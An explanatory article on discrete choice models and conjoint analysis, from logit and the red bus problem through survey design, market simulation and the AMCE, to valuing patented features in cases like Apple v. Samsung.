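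Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's model in 1960. In McFadden's version, half the children choose a pony and half choose a bicycle. Offering a second bicycle in another colour is unlikely to make those who chose the pony give it up.

The mistake is to assume that the noise terms are independent. A commuter may like the red bus for reasons the researcher cannot see, such as being able to read on the way, and those reasons apply equally to the blue bus. Replacing the Gumbel with another distribution wouldn't help if the noise terms stayed independent. McFadden concluded that no formula can solve the problem if it uses only each option's average utility and ignores how similar the options are.

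IIA is also useful because it lets a researcher estimate coefficients from people's choices among only some of the options, and predict a new product's share from its features. In 1984, Jerry Hausman and McFadden based a test of IIA on the first use. They estimated the model on all the options and again on a subset. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically.

Choices between two options at a time may not reveal the problem. In the bus example, commuters split evenly between car and red bus, between car and blue bus, and between the two buses. When all three are available, those even splits are consistent with a third choosing each option, but also with half choosing the car and a quarter choosing each bus. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied a model with normally distributed noise that can be correlated across options, and proved that no number of pairwise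 choices can determine the correlations. Asking people to pick the best of three options is enough to determine them.

### Letting similar options share their noise

The nested logit model, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed in the 1970s, groups similar options together. A commuter in effect chooses first between car and bus, and then between the two buses. Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit* that if each bus alone has utility V, the pair has utility V + (ln 2)/μ_b, where μ_b is larger when there is less noise in the choice between the buses. The second term is the benefit of having two buses to choose from.

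If the car also has utility V and the noise in the first choice has a scale of 1, then:

- at μ_b = 1, the buses get two-thirds of commuters between them, as in the ordinary logit
- at μ_b = 2, they get 59%
- at μ_b = 10, they get 52%
- as μ_b grows without limit, their share approaches one half.

The researcher estimates μ_b from the data but has to decide which options belong together. This is easy for buses and harder for cars, which buyers might group by brand, size or fuel. IIA still holds within each group.

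### Letting coefficients differ between people

Mixed logit drops the assumption that everybody has the same coefficients. Each person chooses according to an ordinary logit, but the coefficients vary across the population, and the researcher estimates their distribution. The predicted share of an option is the average of its logit probability over all those people:

P(i) = ∫ Lᵢ(β) g(β) dβ

Here Lᵢ(β) is the logit probability for someone with coefficients β, and g(β) describes how common such people are.

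This is enough to solve the bus problem. Suppose that half the commuters get 5 more units of utility from a bus than from the car, and the other half get 5 fewer. With only the red bus running, the town splits evenly between bus and car. When the blue bus arrives, the logit formula gives the two buses a combined 99.7% of the bus lovers and 1.3% of the car lovers. Across the town, each bus gets 25.2% of commuters and the car gets 49.5%. IIA still holds for every individual, but it fails for the town as a whole because the blue bus takes nearly all its passengers from the red bus.

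The integral rarely has a simple solution, so a computer draws many sets of coefficients from the distribution and averages the logit probabilities. Brownstone and Train (1999) applied this method to cars in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*. California was planning quotas for vehicles that did not run on petrol, and needed to know whether people would buy them. In an earlier survey, 4,654 respondents had each chosen among six hypothetical vehicles, which could run on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. The mixed logit fitted their choices significantly better than an ordinary logit.

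The estimates also show why such results need careful interpretation. The coefficient on luggage space had an average of 1.70 and a standard deviation of 5.99. Since the model assumed that the coefficient followed a bell curve across people, about 39% of them would have a negative coefficient and prefer less luggage space, other things being equal, which is hard to believe. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, suggest that variation this large reflects unobserved similarities between vehicles as well as differences in taste.

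Differences in taste can also be hard to detect. McFadden and Train simulated samples of 1,000 in which half the people had a coefficient of 1.5 on one feature and the other half −0.5, so one half liked the feature and the other disliked it. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected the difference in only 8% of samples. When half the simulated people cared only about one feature and half only about another, it detected the difference in 40%. An ordinary logit fitted to such data gives roughly the average coefficient, which may not match any individual's.

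### How flexible mixed logit is

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can come as close as one likes to the choice probabilities of any random utility model, under mild conditions such as that exact ties never happen. They first approximate the true utility function by a polynomial in the recorded features, with coefficients that vary between people. They then make the model a mixed logit by adding Gumbel noise to each option, so little that it hardly ever changes anyone's choice.

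Economists often cite this result as a reason to use mixed logit, but it doesn't specify how many polynomial terms to include or what distribution the coefficients should have. It also doesn't guarantee that the data can identify them. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) explains that the result depends on a very rich set of utility functions, such as all polynomials of high degree, and that the resulting model is hard to estimate. Most applied studies instead use a plain weighted sum of features.

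That version is much less flexible. Suppose a café sells small, medium and large coffees, and a researcher describes them only by size. With a weighted sum, each customer's utility either rises or falls steadily with size, so apart from noise nobody likes the medium best. Letting the coefficient vary between customers doesn't help. Adding the square of the size would help, because utility could then peak in the middle. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) shows that a mixed logit of this kind can approximate every random utility model only if, as a rule, the number of features is at least the number of options minus one. Four ways of getting to work, described only by cost and time, don't meet this condition. Giving each option its own constant doesn't remove the restriction, and applied studies often break the condition.

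McFadden and Train's result also covers only random utility models. In any such model, adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. If people sometimes behave otherwise, no mixed logit with a fixed distribution of tastes will reproduce that behavior.

### Estimates for each respondent

The distribution of tastes in a population is enough for many purposes, but a company that wants to know who would buy its new phone may need estimates for each person. *Discrete Choice Modeling* quotes a complaint that economists tend to care about aggregate effects and treat differences between people as a statistical nuisance. Market researchers usually want to estimate those differences, and their standard tool is hierarchical Bayes.

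Each respondent may answer only a dozen questions, too few to estimate ten or twenty coefficients for each one separately. Hierarchical Bayes therefore also uses the other respondents' answers. Suppose we estimate from the whole survey that half the respondents pick the bus over the car 80% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. If a respondent picks the bus in her only question, the odds are four to one that she belongs to the first half. Her predicted chance of picking it again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After three bus choices in a row, the odds are 64 to one and the prediction rises to 79%. Maximum likelihood on her answers alone would give 100% in both cases, which implies an infinite difference in utility between bus and car.

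Analysts usually assume that the coefficients follow a bell curve across the population, and they estimate the curve and each respondent's coefficients together. The computer starts with a guess at the curve. It draws plausible coefficients for each respondent, given the curve and her answers, and then draws a new curve, given everyone's coefficients. After thousands of rounds, the average of a respondent's draws is the estimate of her coefficients, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain that estimate is.

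The method pulls estimates for respondents with unusual tastes towards the average, most strongly when they have answered few questions or answered them erratically. A respondent's estimates may then mostly reflect other people's answers. The method also still confuses scale with noise, since a respondent with large coefficients may have strong preferences or may just answer carefully.

### Forecasting a railway's passengers

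In the early 1970s, McFadden tested the logit model on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. Planners mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and predict that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. These models leave out individual circumstances, such as whether a person has a car that day, and are difficult to use for predicting the effect of an entirely new kind of transport. McFadden's team instead modeled the choices of individual travelers.

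The team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, modelled how their choices depended on things like waiting times and the distance to a bus stop, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden reported the results in ACCESS Magazine:

| | BART's share of work trips |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1973 | about 15% |
| McFadden's forecast | 6.3% |
| Outcome, 1975 | 6.2% |

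The official forecast was more than twice the outcome. McFadden says that it was based only loosely on gravity models and partly on boosterism for BART, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the two methods. He also admits that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so they gave too little weight to reaching stations by car or bus, and they overestimated how many people would keep using buses once BART had opened. Their total was accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, but the model was much less accurate about how people would travel. McFadden thinks forecasters can now do better with new products by also asking people what they would choose in well-structured hypothetical situations.

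## How a conjoint study is designed and analysed

A survey can test products that nobody sells yet, but the results depend heavily on which products the researcher invents. Market researchers have developed methods for such surveys since the late 1960s, under the name conjoint analysis.

Conjoint analysis takes its name from a 1964 paper on conjoint measurement by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey. They worked out when a person's ranking of items that differ in several ways is enough to put each attribute on a numerical scale. Suppose someone ranks a heavy laptop with long battery life above a light one with short battery life. If the laptops are otherwise the same, the extra battery life matters more to her than the lower weight. With enough such comparisons, a researcher can narrow down how much more.

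Paul Green, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Vithala Rao published the first article on conjoint analysis in a marketing journal in 1971, according to *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001). Respondents in early studies sorted cards, each describing a product, from best to worst. Richard Johnson proposed a table that crossed two attributes at a time. In an example from Sawtooth Software (2019), which sells conjoint software, a car buyer ranks nine combinations of origin and drive type, placing an all-wheel-drive car from the Far East first and a rear-wheel-drive car from the United States last.

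Researchers soon found that ratings gave better data than rankings, and that they could analyse ratings with ordinary regression. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined designed products with McFadden's logit model, so that respondents could pick one product from a set. Most studies now use choices, according to Hauser's *Note on Conjoint Analysis* (2015).

### Choosing attributes and levels

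Suppose a company is designing a laptop and wants to know how buyers trade off battery life, weight and price. Researchers usually identify the attributes that matter through interviews, focus groups and the company's knowledge of its market. They then choose levels for each attribute, which in this example are 10 or 15 hours, 1.5 or 2 kg, and $900 or $1,100.

Respondents may make assumptions about attributes the study leaves out. Someone who sees a light laptop for $900 may assume it has a slow processor, and her answer will then partly reflect her dislike of slow processors. In a study of laptop bags that Hauser describes, the researchers asked respondents to assume the bags were otherwise identical. That probably helps, but nobody can check whether respondents actually do this.

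Price is particularly hard to vary because it usually rises with quality. If the researcher varies it independently, some products will be such bargains that respondents may stop taking them seriously, as Goldberg, Green and Wind (1984) point out in *Conjoint Analysis of Price Premiums for Hotel Amenities*. If price always rises with quality, the data, like sales records, cannot separate the two. One compromise is to start from a realistic price for each product and raise or lower it by an amount set by the design. Larger changes separate price from quality better but make the products less believable.

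### Building the profiles

A profile is a complete description of one product. Three attributes with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible laptops. A respondent could rate all eight, which would be a full factorial design. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A credit card study that Green and colleagues describe had 12 attributes with two to six levels each, or 186,624 possible cards.

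Researchers therefore use a small fraction of the combinations. They often choose an orthogonal one, in which each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of every other. For the laptops, four profiles are enough. The ratings, out of 100, are one respondent's (made up, like everything else about this laptop study):

| Laptop | Battery | Weight | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
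| 1 | 10 hours | 2 kg | $1,100 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 hours | 1.5 kg | $900 | 72 |
| 3 | 15 hours | 2 kg | $900 | 84 |
| 4 | 15 hours | 1.5 kg | $1,100 | 56 |

The two 15-hour laptops average 70 points and the two 10-hour ones average 46, so the longer battery life adds 24. Weight and price don't distort this comparison because each pair has one light and one heavy laptop, and one cheap and one expensive one. The same calculation gives 12 points for the lower weight and 40 for the lower price. For the credit cards, 64 profiles were enough, and each respondent saw eight of them. Hauser gives a design that covers 16 two-level features of a handheld GPS device with 32 profiles instead of all 65,536.

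These savings depend on assuming that attributes do not interact, so that a long battery life is worth the same in a light laptop as in a heavy one. Suppose the respondent travels a lot and gives 16 extra points to any laptop that is both light and long-lasting. Laptop 4 now gets 72, and the averages imply that the lower price is worth 32 points instead of 40, even though her feelings about price haven't changed. The only laptop in the design with both features is expensive, so her bonus raises the average score for expensive laptops. Using all eight profiles would have given the correct 40. Researchers who expect an interaction can use a larger fraction of the profiles to estimate it.

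### Setting the choice tasks

In a choice-based study, the researcher puts profiles into sets and asks respondents which one they would buy. Suppose one task offers these two, with prices between the original levels:

- Laptop A: 15 hours, 2 kg, $1,000
- Laptop B: 10 hours, 1.5 kg, $950

Suppose product A has five more hours of battery life than product B, but B is half a kilo lighter and $50 cheaper. If a respondent picks A and hasn't made a mistake, she values the extra battery life more than the lower weight and price combined. When she chooses from a set of four products, her choice gives three such inequalities, one for each product she rejected. Hauser calculates that 16 sets of four would give 48 inequalities per person.

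Researchers learn more from a choice task when the options are similarly attractive. If one laptop is lighter, cheaper and longer-lasting than the rest, almost everyone will pick it, and the researcher learns mainly who was paying attention. To write tasks with closely matched options, the researcher needs a rough idea of people's preferences in advance, perhaps from a pilot study.

There is no fixed rule for the number of tasks. More tasks make the estimates more precise, but they also tire respondents, who then answer carelessly. Respondents in a wine study that Hauser describes chose from 12 sets of four bottles. Green and colleagues call choice-based studies "a mixed blessing" because a respondent may face ten or more scenarios, each with eight or more brands.

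The researcher must also decide whether to offer an outside option, such as "I would buy none of these". Without it, a person who would never spend $900 on a laptop must still choose between laptops at that price, and the researcher learns only which she prefers, not whether she would buy either. But respondents can also use the option to avoid a difficult comparison, which would make demand look weaker than it is.

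### Estimating part-worths

Analysts fit ratings with regression and choices with a logit model, often adding hierarchical Bayes to get estimates for each respondent. Hauser advises great caution with these individual estimates because they are so imprecise, though the distribution across the population can be estimated very precisely.

One level of each attribute gets a part-worth of zero. The credit card study had 35 levels across 12 attributes, which left 35 − 12 = 23 part-worths to estimate. Suppose the laptop study produces these:

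- 15 hours of battery life instead of 10: 0.6
- 1.5 kg instead of 2 kg: 0.3
- each dollar of price: −0.005

Laptop A's utility is then 0.6 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −4.4, and laptop B's is 0.3 − 0.005 × 950 = −4.45. The zero point is arbitrary, so negative values don't mean that buyers dislike the laptops. By the logit formula, the probability that a buyer chooses A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.51.

A single coefficient for price assumes that an increase from $900 to $1,000 puts buyers off as much as one from $1,000 to $1,100. If buyers are especially reluctant to pay four-figure prices, that assumption is wrong. The analyst could instead give each price its own part-worth, but would then have more numbers to estimate.

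The wine study examined bottle closures in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Among Americans, screw caps had the lowest average part-worth of the four closures, below even synthetic corks, while Australians and New Zealanders liked them as much as traditional corks. The amount of noise in people's choices may differ between countries, so it is safer to compare the order of the closures within each country than the sizes of the part-worths.

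### Attribute importance

Reports for clients often state how important each attribute is, as a percentage. The usual calculation takes the gap between the best and worst levels of each attribute and divides it by the sum of all the gaps. With prices from $900 to $1,100, the gap for price is 200 × 0.005 = 1.0. The total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.9, so price accounts for 1.0/1.9 ≈ 53%. If the researcher had tested prices up to $1,300, the gap would have been 2.0:

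| | Prices $900–$1,100 | Prices $900–$1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery life | 32% | 21% |
| Weight | 16% | 10% |
| Price | 53% | 69% |

The buyers are the same in both columns, and a dollar matters equally to them in each. The percentages change only because the researcher tested a wider range of prices. "Price is the most important attribute" therefore means little unless the report gives the price range, and comparing percentages from studies with different ranges can be badly misleading. Attributes with more levels also tend to come out as more important, even when the range is the same.

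Averaging can also hide an attribute that everybody cares about. Suppose the study had included screen size, and a large screen was worth +1 to half the buyers and −1 to the other half. Its average part-worth would be zero, so its importance calculated from the averages would also be zero. If importance were calculated for each buyer separately, with prices up to $1,100, screen size would have an importance of 1/2.9, or 34%.

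### Simulating a market

Companies usually care more about sales than about part-worths. A market simulator is a program, often just a spreadsheet, that adds up each competing product's part-worths and predicts its share. Suppose a company is considering laptop C, which runs for 15 hours, weighs 1.5 kg and costs $1,100. Its utility is 0.9 − 5.5 = −4.6. Among people who will buy one of the three laptops, the logit formula gives predicted shares of 36% for A, 34% for B and 30% for C.

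If the company cuts C's price to $1,050, its share rises to 35%, and its revenue per 100 buyers rises from about $32,500 to $36,800. But if each laptop costs $800 to make, profit falls slightly, from about $8,870 to $8,750. The price cut is worse for a company that also makes A, because many of C's buyers would otherwise have bought A.

These shares are calculated from one set of part-worths for everybody, so C takes buyers from A and B in proportion to their shares, as in the red bus problem. Simulators often reduce this error by predicting each respondent's choice from her own part-worths and then adding up the predictions. Someone still has to guess how competitors will respond. Hauser notes that rivals might well cut their prices when a cheap new product appears.

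Simulators also need the outside option to predict total sales. Suppose having either laptop is worth 4.4 units of utility and buying nothing is worth 0. When only A and B are on sale, 34% of people buy A, 32% buy B and 34% buy neither. If both prices rise by $100, the shares become 28%, 26% and 46%. A model without the outside option would predict a 51–49 split both before and after the increase, because it assumes everyone buys one of the two laptops.

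Forecasts from such studies can be quite accurate. In 1992 New Jersey and New York were planning E-ZPass, which charges tolls through an electronic tag in the car. More than 3,000 people watched an 11-minute video about the system and evaluated versions that varied in seven attributes, such as the cost and the number of lanes. The study forecast that 49% of drivers would eventually use E-ZPass, and seven years later 44% did. Green, Krieger and Wind report this result, but Green and Krieger had helped design the study, and researchers may be less keen to publish inaccurate forecasts.

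### Courtyard by Marriott

The best-known product designed using conjoint analysis is a hotel chain. In the early 1980s, Marriott wanted to attract business travellers who didn't need everything an expensive hotel offers. It also wanted to avoid taking customers from its existing hotels, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *It's Not Easy Being Paul Green*.

Besides price, the study covered seven areas: the building's exterior, room decor, food, lounges, general services, leisure and security. These areas included about 50 attributes with 160 levels. In 2001, Green and colleagues believed it was the largest conjoint study yet conducted. The team showed people pictures and three-dimensional models. It also furnished experimental rooms, varying the decor according to a design.

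Wind, Green and colleagues (1989) report in *Courtyard by Marriott* that the study guided which travellers Marriott targeted, how it presented the hotels, and their layout and services. Marriott adopted almost all of the design recommendations. The chain grew from three hotels in 1983 to more than 300 in 1990 and about 450 by 2001, with annual sales in the billions of dollars. Marriott later used similar methods for other hotels and for time-share flats.

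The chain's growth is good evidence that the study did not seriously mislead Marriott. It is much weaker evidence for conjoint analysis itself, because nobody knows how the chain would have done if experienced hotel managers had designed it without the survey. The account of the study's success also comes largely from people who worked on the study.

Goldberg and colleagues give a closer look at how a study of this size works. They don't name their client, a large hotel chain, but it used the results to develop a new chain, and two of the researchers also worked on Courtyard. The sample was 180 people from nine American metropolitan areas who had recently stayed in a hotel on business. With 43 attributes, no respondent could evaluate enough complete hotels to reveal all her part-worths, so the interview, which took about 35 minutes, had three stages:

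1. Respondents saw each attribute's levels with the extra cost of each, such as $0.85 for a recorded phone message. They marked the level they most preferred and any they found unacceptable.
2. They divided 100 points among six areas of the hotel according to importance. The room got 32 on average and the lounge 8.
3. They rated five complete hotels, each with a total price. These came from a set of 50, which stood in for 15,625 combinations.

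Because the first-stage answers took account of cost, a low part-worth could mean that a feature was unattractive or merely overpriced. Respondents preferred a small two-storey hotel to a 12-storey one that cost $7.15 more, and a plain rectangular pool to a dearer indoor-outdoor one. They liked having the pool in a courtyard, which cost nothing extra. (The researchers disguised the real prices but kept the relationships between them.)

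The first two stages did not predict the third well. The total price affected people's ratings of the complete hotels even after the analysis accounted for their views on each part and its cost. Goldberg and colleagues use Amos Tversky's example of a car buyer to illustrate this. The buyer agrees that air conditioning is worth $375, and then that power steering, power brakes and a radio are each worth their price, but he prefers the basic model when he sees the total.

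Even with the total price included, the model correctly predicted which of the five hotels a respondent would rate highest only 36% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Weighting all six areas equally, instead of by the importance people had stated, gave 42%, though the difference between 36% and 42% was not statistically significant. A model that predicts individuals poorly can still be useful for designing a hotel, because some individual errors cancel out across thousands of guests.

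### Ratings, choices and other formats

The main variants of conjoint analysis differ in what they ask people to do. Best-worst scaling, which Louviere developed, is a close relative.

| Method | The respondent's task | What the researcher can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings-based | Score one product at a time | Part-worths in rating points |
| Choice-based | Pick one product from a set, or none | Part-worths in logit units, and predicted shares |
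| Adaptive | Answer questions that a computer selects using earlier answers | Part-worths for each person, even with many attributes |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the best and worst items in a list | The relative value of each item on a single scale |

A rating contains more information than a choice, because it shows how much more someone likes one laptop than another. But people use rating scales differently, and a score of 84 does not show whether the person would buy the laptop. Choosing is closer to what people do in a shop, and the logit model turns choices directly into predicted shares. Each choice reveals little, though, so the researcher needs many.

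Adaptive methods try to ask each respondent the questions that matter most for her. In the program that Johnson developed in the 1980s, people first said how desirable each level was and how important each attribute was. They then saw pairs of products described on only two or three attributes, and said which they preferred and by how much. The laptop bag study covered ten features, three at a time, with only about 16 questions per person. Showing only a few attributes keeps each question easy, but people may value battery life differently when they see it next to weight alone than when they see a full description.

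Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question by asking people to pick both the best and the worst item. With four items, the two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. In one version, the items are the features of a single product. A respondent who sees laptop A might say that the 15-hour battery is its best feature and the $1,000 price its worst. This puts features from different attributes on a common scale, which ordinary part-worths don't do because each attribute has its own arbitrary zero. However, it doesn't show whether the respondent would buy the laptop.

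### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists use the same kind of experiment to study how voters judge candidates, or which immigrants people would admit. They often report results without estimating utilities. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which became a standard measure. It is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes from one level to another.

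The calculation is simple if the researcher sets every attribute at random. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), who tested simulated respondents in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, write it as a difference between two marginal means:

AMCE = M(new level) − M(old level)

The marginal mean M(a) is the probability that people choose a profile with level a, averaged over the profile's other attributes and the profiles it might compete against. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the marginal means of different levels, without any assumption about the form of people's utility functions.

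Suppose the laptop study had paired laptops at random, with prices of $900 and $1,100 equally common. From the part-worths above, people would choose a 15-hour laptop 56.5% of the time and a 10-hour one 43.5% of the time, so the AMCE of the longer battery life is 13 percentage points. If the higher price had been $1,300, the AMCE would have been about 10 points, because price would have had a larger effect on people's choices. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai emphasise that the AMCE depends on the mix of profiles in this way. If a study's hypothetical candidates have combinations of attributes that real candidates rarely have, its average effects may not apply to real elections.

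The AMCE combines how many people favour a feature with how often it decides their choice, so a positive AMCE does not necessarily mean that most people prefer the feature. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational.

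Suppose candidates differ only in whether they support a new stadium and whether they have experience in office, each set by a separate coin flip. Of 100 voters, 40 want the stadium and vote on that issue whenever the candidates differ on it. The other 60 oppose it but care more about experience, so the stadium affects their vote only when the candidates are equally experienced. Supporting the stadium raises a candidate's chance of being picked by 50 points in the first group and lowers it by 25 points in the second. The AMCE averages these effects over all voters, giving 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = +5 points, even though 60% of voters oppose the stadium.

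*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a measure of an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which election researchers want to know. The AMCE measures this effect however much voters' preferences differ in direction or strength. The paper adds that real elections almost never involve two candidates who differ in only one respect, so the majority's preference in such a contest may be of little practical interest. In the example, supporting the stadium does raise a candidate's average vote share by 5 points across the possible contests.

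Both sides have the arithmetic right and disagree mostly about which question the AMCE answers. It is a reasonable measure of an attribute's effect on votes, but researchers should not describe it as what most voters want. A higher average vote share also doesn't always help a candidate win. Suppose a supporter of the stadium faces an opponent of it, and she gets all 100 votes if she alone has experience and 40 votes otherwise. Across the four possible combinations of experience, she averages 55 votes but loses three of the contests. The paper that defends the AMCE also examines using conjoint data to estimate an attribute's effect on the probability of winning, which in this example would be negative for supporting the stadium.

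## Turning feature utilities into dollar values

The made-up laptop study gave a 15-hour battery a part-worth of 0.6 and each dollar of price a part-worth of −0.005. These units are of little use to a company setting a price or a court deciding what a patent is worth. To get an amount in dollars, researchers divide the battery's part-worth by the absolute value of the part-worth for a dollar of price.

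### The willingness-to-pay ratio

Suppose the maker of a 10-hour laptop fits the longer battery and raises the price by x dollars. The battery adds 0.6 to the laptop's utility, and the higher price takes away 0.005x. A buyer is indifferent between the old version and the new one when these cancel out:

0.6 − 0.005x = 0, so x = 0.6/0.005 = $120

In general, WTP = β_f/β_p, where β_f is the feature's part-worth and β_p is the utility lost per extra dollar. By the same calculation, the lower weight is worth 0.3/0.005 = $60. A WTP figure always compares two levels. The $120 is the value of 15 hours of battery life instead of 10, and it doesn't measure what a buyer would pay to have a battery at all.

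The amount of noise in people's choices cancels out of this ratio, as it did for the commuters surveyed in the office and on the platform. But the ratio depends on the assumption that a dollar matters equally at every price. *Valuation of Patented Product Features* (Allenby, Brazell and colleagues, 2014) points out that, under this assumption, the most a buyer would pay to gain the battery equals the least she would accept to give it up. A study that uses this formula therefore cannot detect a gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, even if its respondents have one.

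### People who hardly react to price

Dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives a very large WTP, which can distort the average. Suppose three buyers all have a battery part-worth of 0.6, but each extra dollar of price lowers their utility by 0.006, 0.004 and 0.0001 units respectively. Their WTPs are $100, $150 and $6,000, which average $2,083. Averaging the price coefficients before dividing gives $178.

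The third buyer may be rich, she may have ignored the prices in the survey, or her price coefficient may be a poor estimate from a dozen answers. If the coefficient were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, her WTP would fall by half. If it had the wrong sign, implying that she prefers higher prices, her WTP would be −$6,000. When a researcher assumes that price coefficients follow a bell curve across the population, some of them will be arbitrarily close to zero, and the average WTP will not converge, however many people the computer simulates.

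Researchers can report the median, drop extreme respondents, or force every price coefficient to have the right sign. Allenby and colleagues forced the sign, which still allows coefficients close to zero. In a companion paper, *Economic valuation of product features* (Allenby, Brazell and colleagues, 2014), they also had to limit how much price sensitivity could vary between people. Without that limit, so many simulated buyers were almost indifferent to price that the model sometimes predicted prices above $500 for an ordinary compact camera.

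### Why willingness to pay is not a market price

What the laptop company can charge depends on competition as well as WTP, so even a precise estimate of WTP is not enough to set the price. Suppose every manufacturer can fit the longer battery for $30. A company that charged $120 extra would lose customers to a rival charging $100, which would lose them to another charging $80, and so on down towards $30. Buyers would still value the battery at $120, so they would keep most of the benefit.

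A company with a patent doesn't face that kind of competition, but it still has to set one price for many different buyers. Suppose 90 out of 100 customers would pay $20 for a feature that costs nothing to add, and the other 10 would pay $150. The average WTP is $33. The company earns $2,000 by charging $20 and selling to everyone, $1,500 by charging $150, and only $330 by charging the average. Its best price depends on the customers who would stop buying if the price rose slightly, and the average doesn't identify them.

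Allenby and colleagues therefore define the value of a feature to a company as the extra profit it brings once all the companies in the market have adjusted their prices. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate demand for the competing products from a conjoint study that includes the main brands and an outside option.
2. Find the prices at which no company could earn more by changing its own price alone (a Nash equilibrium), when nobody has the feature. A company's profit is the number of potential customers × its share × (price − cost).
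3. Add the feature to one company's product, with any extra cost, and find the new equilibrium.
4. Subtract that company's first profit from its second.

### The swivel-screen study

The researchers tried this on compact digital cameras in August 2013, treating a swivelling display as if it were patented. They recruited camera owners from an internet panel, and 501 completed the survey. They removed 33, including 23 who never wanted to buy any camera and six who always chose the same brand, which left 468.

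Each respondent saw 16 sets of four cameras. The cameras varied in brand, resolution, zoom, video quality, Wi-Fi, swivel screen and price, which ran from $79 to $279 (one passage in the paper gives $379). Respondents first picked the best of the four and then said whether they would buy it at that price. The researchers asked in two steps because people tend to overstate their interest in buying when "none of these" is just one more option in the set. Half the respondents finished all 16 tasks in under four minutes, or about 14 seconds a task.

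For the market calculation, the researchers assumed four basic cameras that cost $75 each to make. They then added a swivel screen to the Nikon, which raised its cost by $5.

| | Price, no swivel screens | Price, screen on the Nikon | Share, no swivel screens | Share, screen on the Nikon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon | $207.59 | $263.83 | 10.7% | 10.9% |
| Canon | $188.79 | $186.55 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
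| Sony | $172.87 | $172.24 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Panasonic | $185.00 | $177.84 | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| No purchase | | | 53.0% | 52.5% |

Nikon's profit rose by about 42%, almost entirely because it could charge $56.24 more. The average willingness to pay for the screen was $64.66. If the researchers had held all prices fixed, as experts in some patent cases have done, they would have predicted that Nikon's share would grow by almost five percentage points instead of 0.2.

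The difference between $64.66 and $56.24 is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for average WTP ran from $25 to $110, and the interval for the increase in profit ran from 26% to 58%. Allenby and colleagues conclude that samples of the usual size are too small for this purpose. The gap also depends on which company adds the feature. If Sony had added the screen, it could have raised its price by only about half the average WTP.

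They also calculated that if Sony copied Nikon's screen, Nikon would cut its price from about $264 to $225 and keep roughly the same market share. Comparing market shares would therefore miss most of the damage to Nikon. The researchers put Nikon's loss of profit at 11%, which seems inconsistent with their prices. If each camera costs $80 to make, that price cut would reduce the profit on it by about 21%.

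The equilibrium method answers a company's question better than WTP does, but it needs more assumptions. The researchers had to choose the costs and the competing cameras, and they assumed that no company would enter or leave the market. They did not compare the predicted prices with real ones. Lawyers seem to have been slow to adopt the method. In May 2020, Chao and Donovan searched a legal database and found no brief or decision that used it (*Does Conjoint Analysis Reliably Value Patents?*, 2021).

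### Apple v. Samsung

A company that wins an American patent case can recover the profits it lost or a reasonable royalty, and the award should reflect only what the patented feature contributed. That contribution is difficult to isolate in a phone, which may contain many thousands of patented features. Experts have tried counting lines of code or measuring how much of a chip the invention takes up. Conjoint analysis has the advantage of using evidence about how much buyers value the feature.

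Apple sued Samsung over several patents in 2011 and hired John Hauser, the MIT marketing professor who later wrote the *Note on Conjoint Analysis*. He surveyed owners of the Samsung phones and tablets in dispute. *Declaration of John R. Hauser* (2012) illustrates the method with an owner who pays $210 for a phone with the patented feature when an otherwise identical phone without it costs $200. That owner values the feature at at least $10.

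In the actual survey, each respondent made 16 choices among four devices that varied in price and six other attributes. One of the six was the touchscreen, which included the patented features. Hauser added the other five, such as the camera and storage, partly to hide which one he was interested in. According to Chao and Donovan, he testified that buyers would pay $39 more for pinch-to-zoom on a $199 phone. They doubt that such a small improvement could be worth so much.

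Samsung's experts included Jerry Wind, who had worked on the Courtyard by Marriott study. Hauser describes and answers their criticisms in *Reply Declaration of John R. Hauser* (2012), so this account of the dispute comes from one side:

- **No real money.** Wind said the results were unreliable because choosing an expensive phone in a survey has no consequences. When Apple's lawyers questioned him, he could remember only one conjoint study of his own since 1970 that had used real money. He agreed that realistic questions mattered more.
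- **Irrational predictions.** Wind used Hauser's estimates to predict that some people would choose the dearer of two identical phones. Hauser replied that Wind had found no such choice in the data, and that the predictions came from random noise in the model.
- **Values too high.** Wind said that the estimated values came close to the price of a whole phone. Hauser answered that the patented features together were worth less than people had paid for their phones, and that a phone with a two-year contract could cost over $2,000.
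- **Values too low.** Another expert, R. Sukumar, noted that Samsung charged $100 to double a tablet's storage, far more than Hauser's average value. Hauser pointed out that only some customers buy the extra storage. In his phone survey, 7% valued going from 16 to 32 GB at more than $100.
- **Missing options.** Wind objected that respondents could not refuse to buy any phone. Hauser said that this option was unnecessary for measuring how much Samsung's own customers valued a feature.

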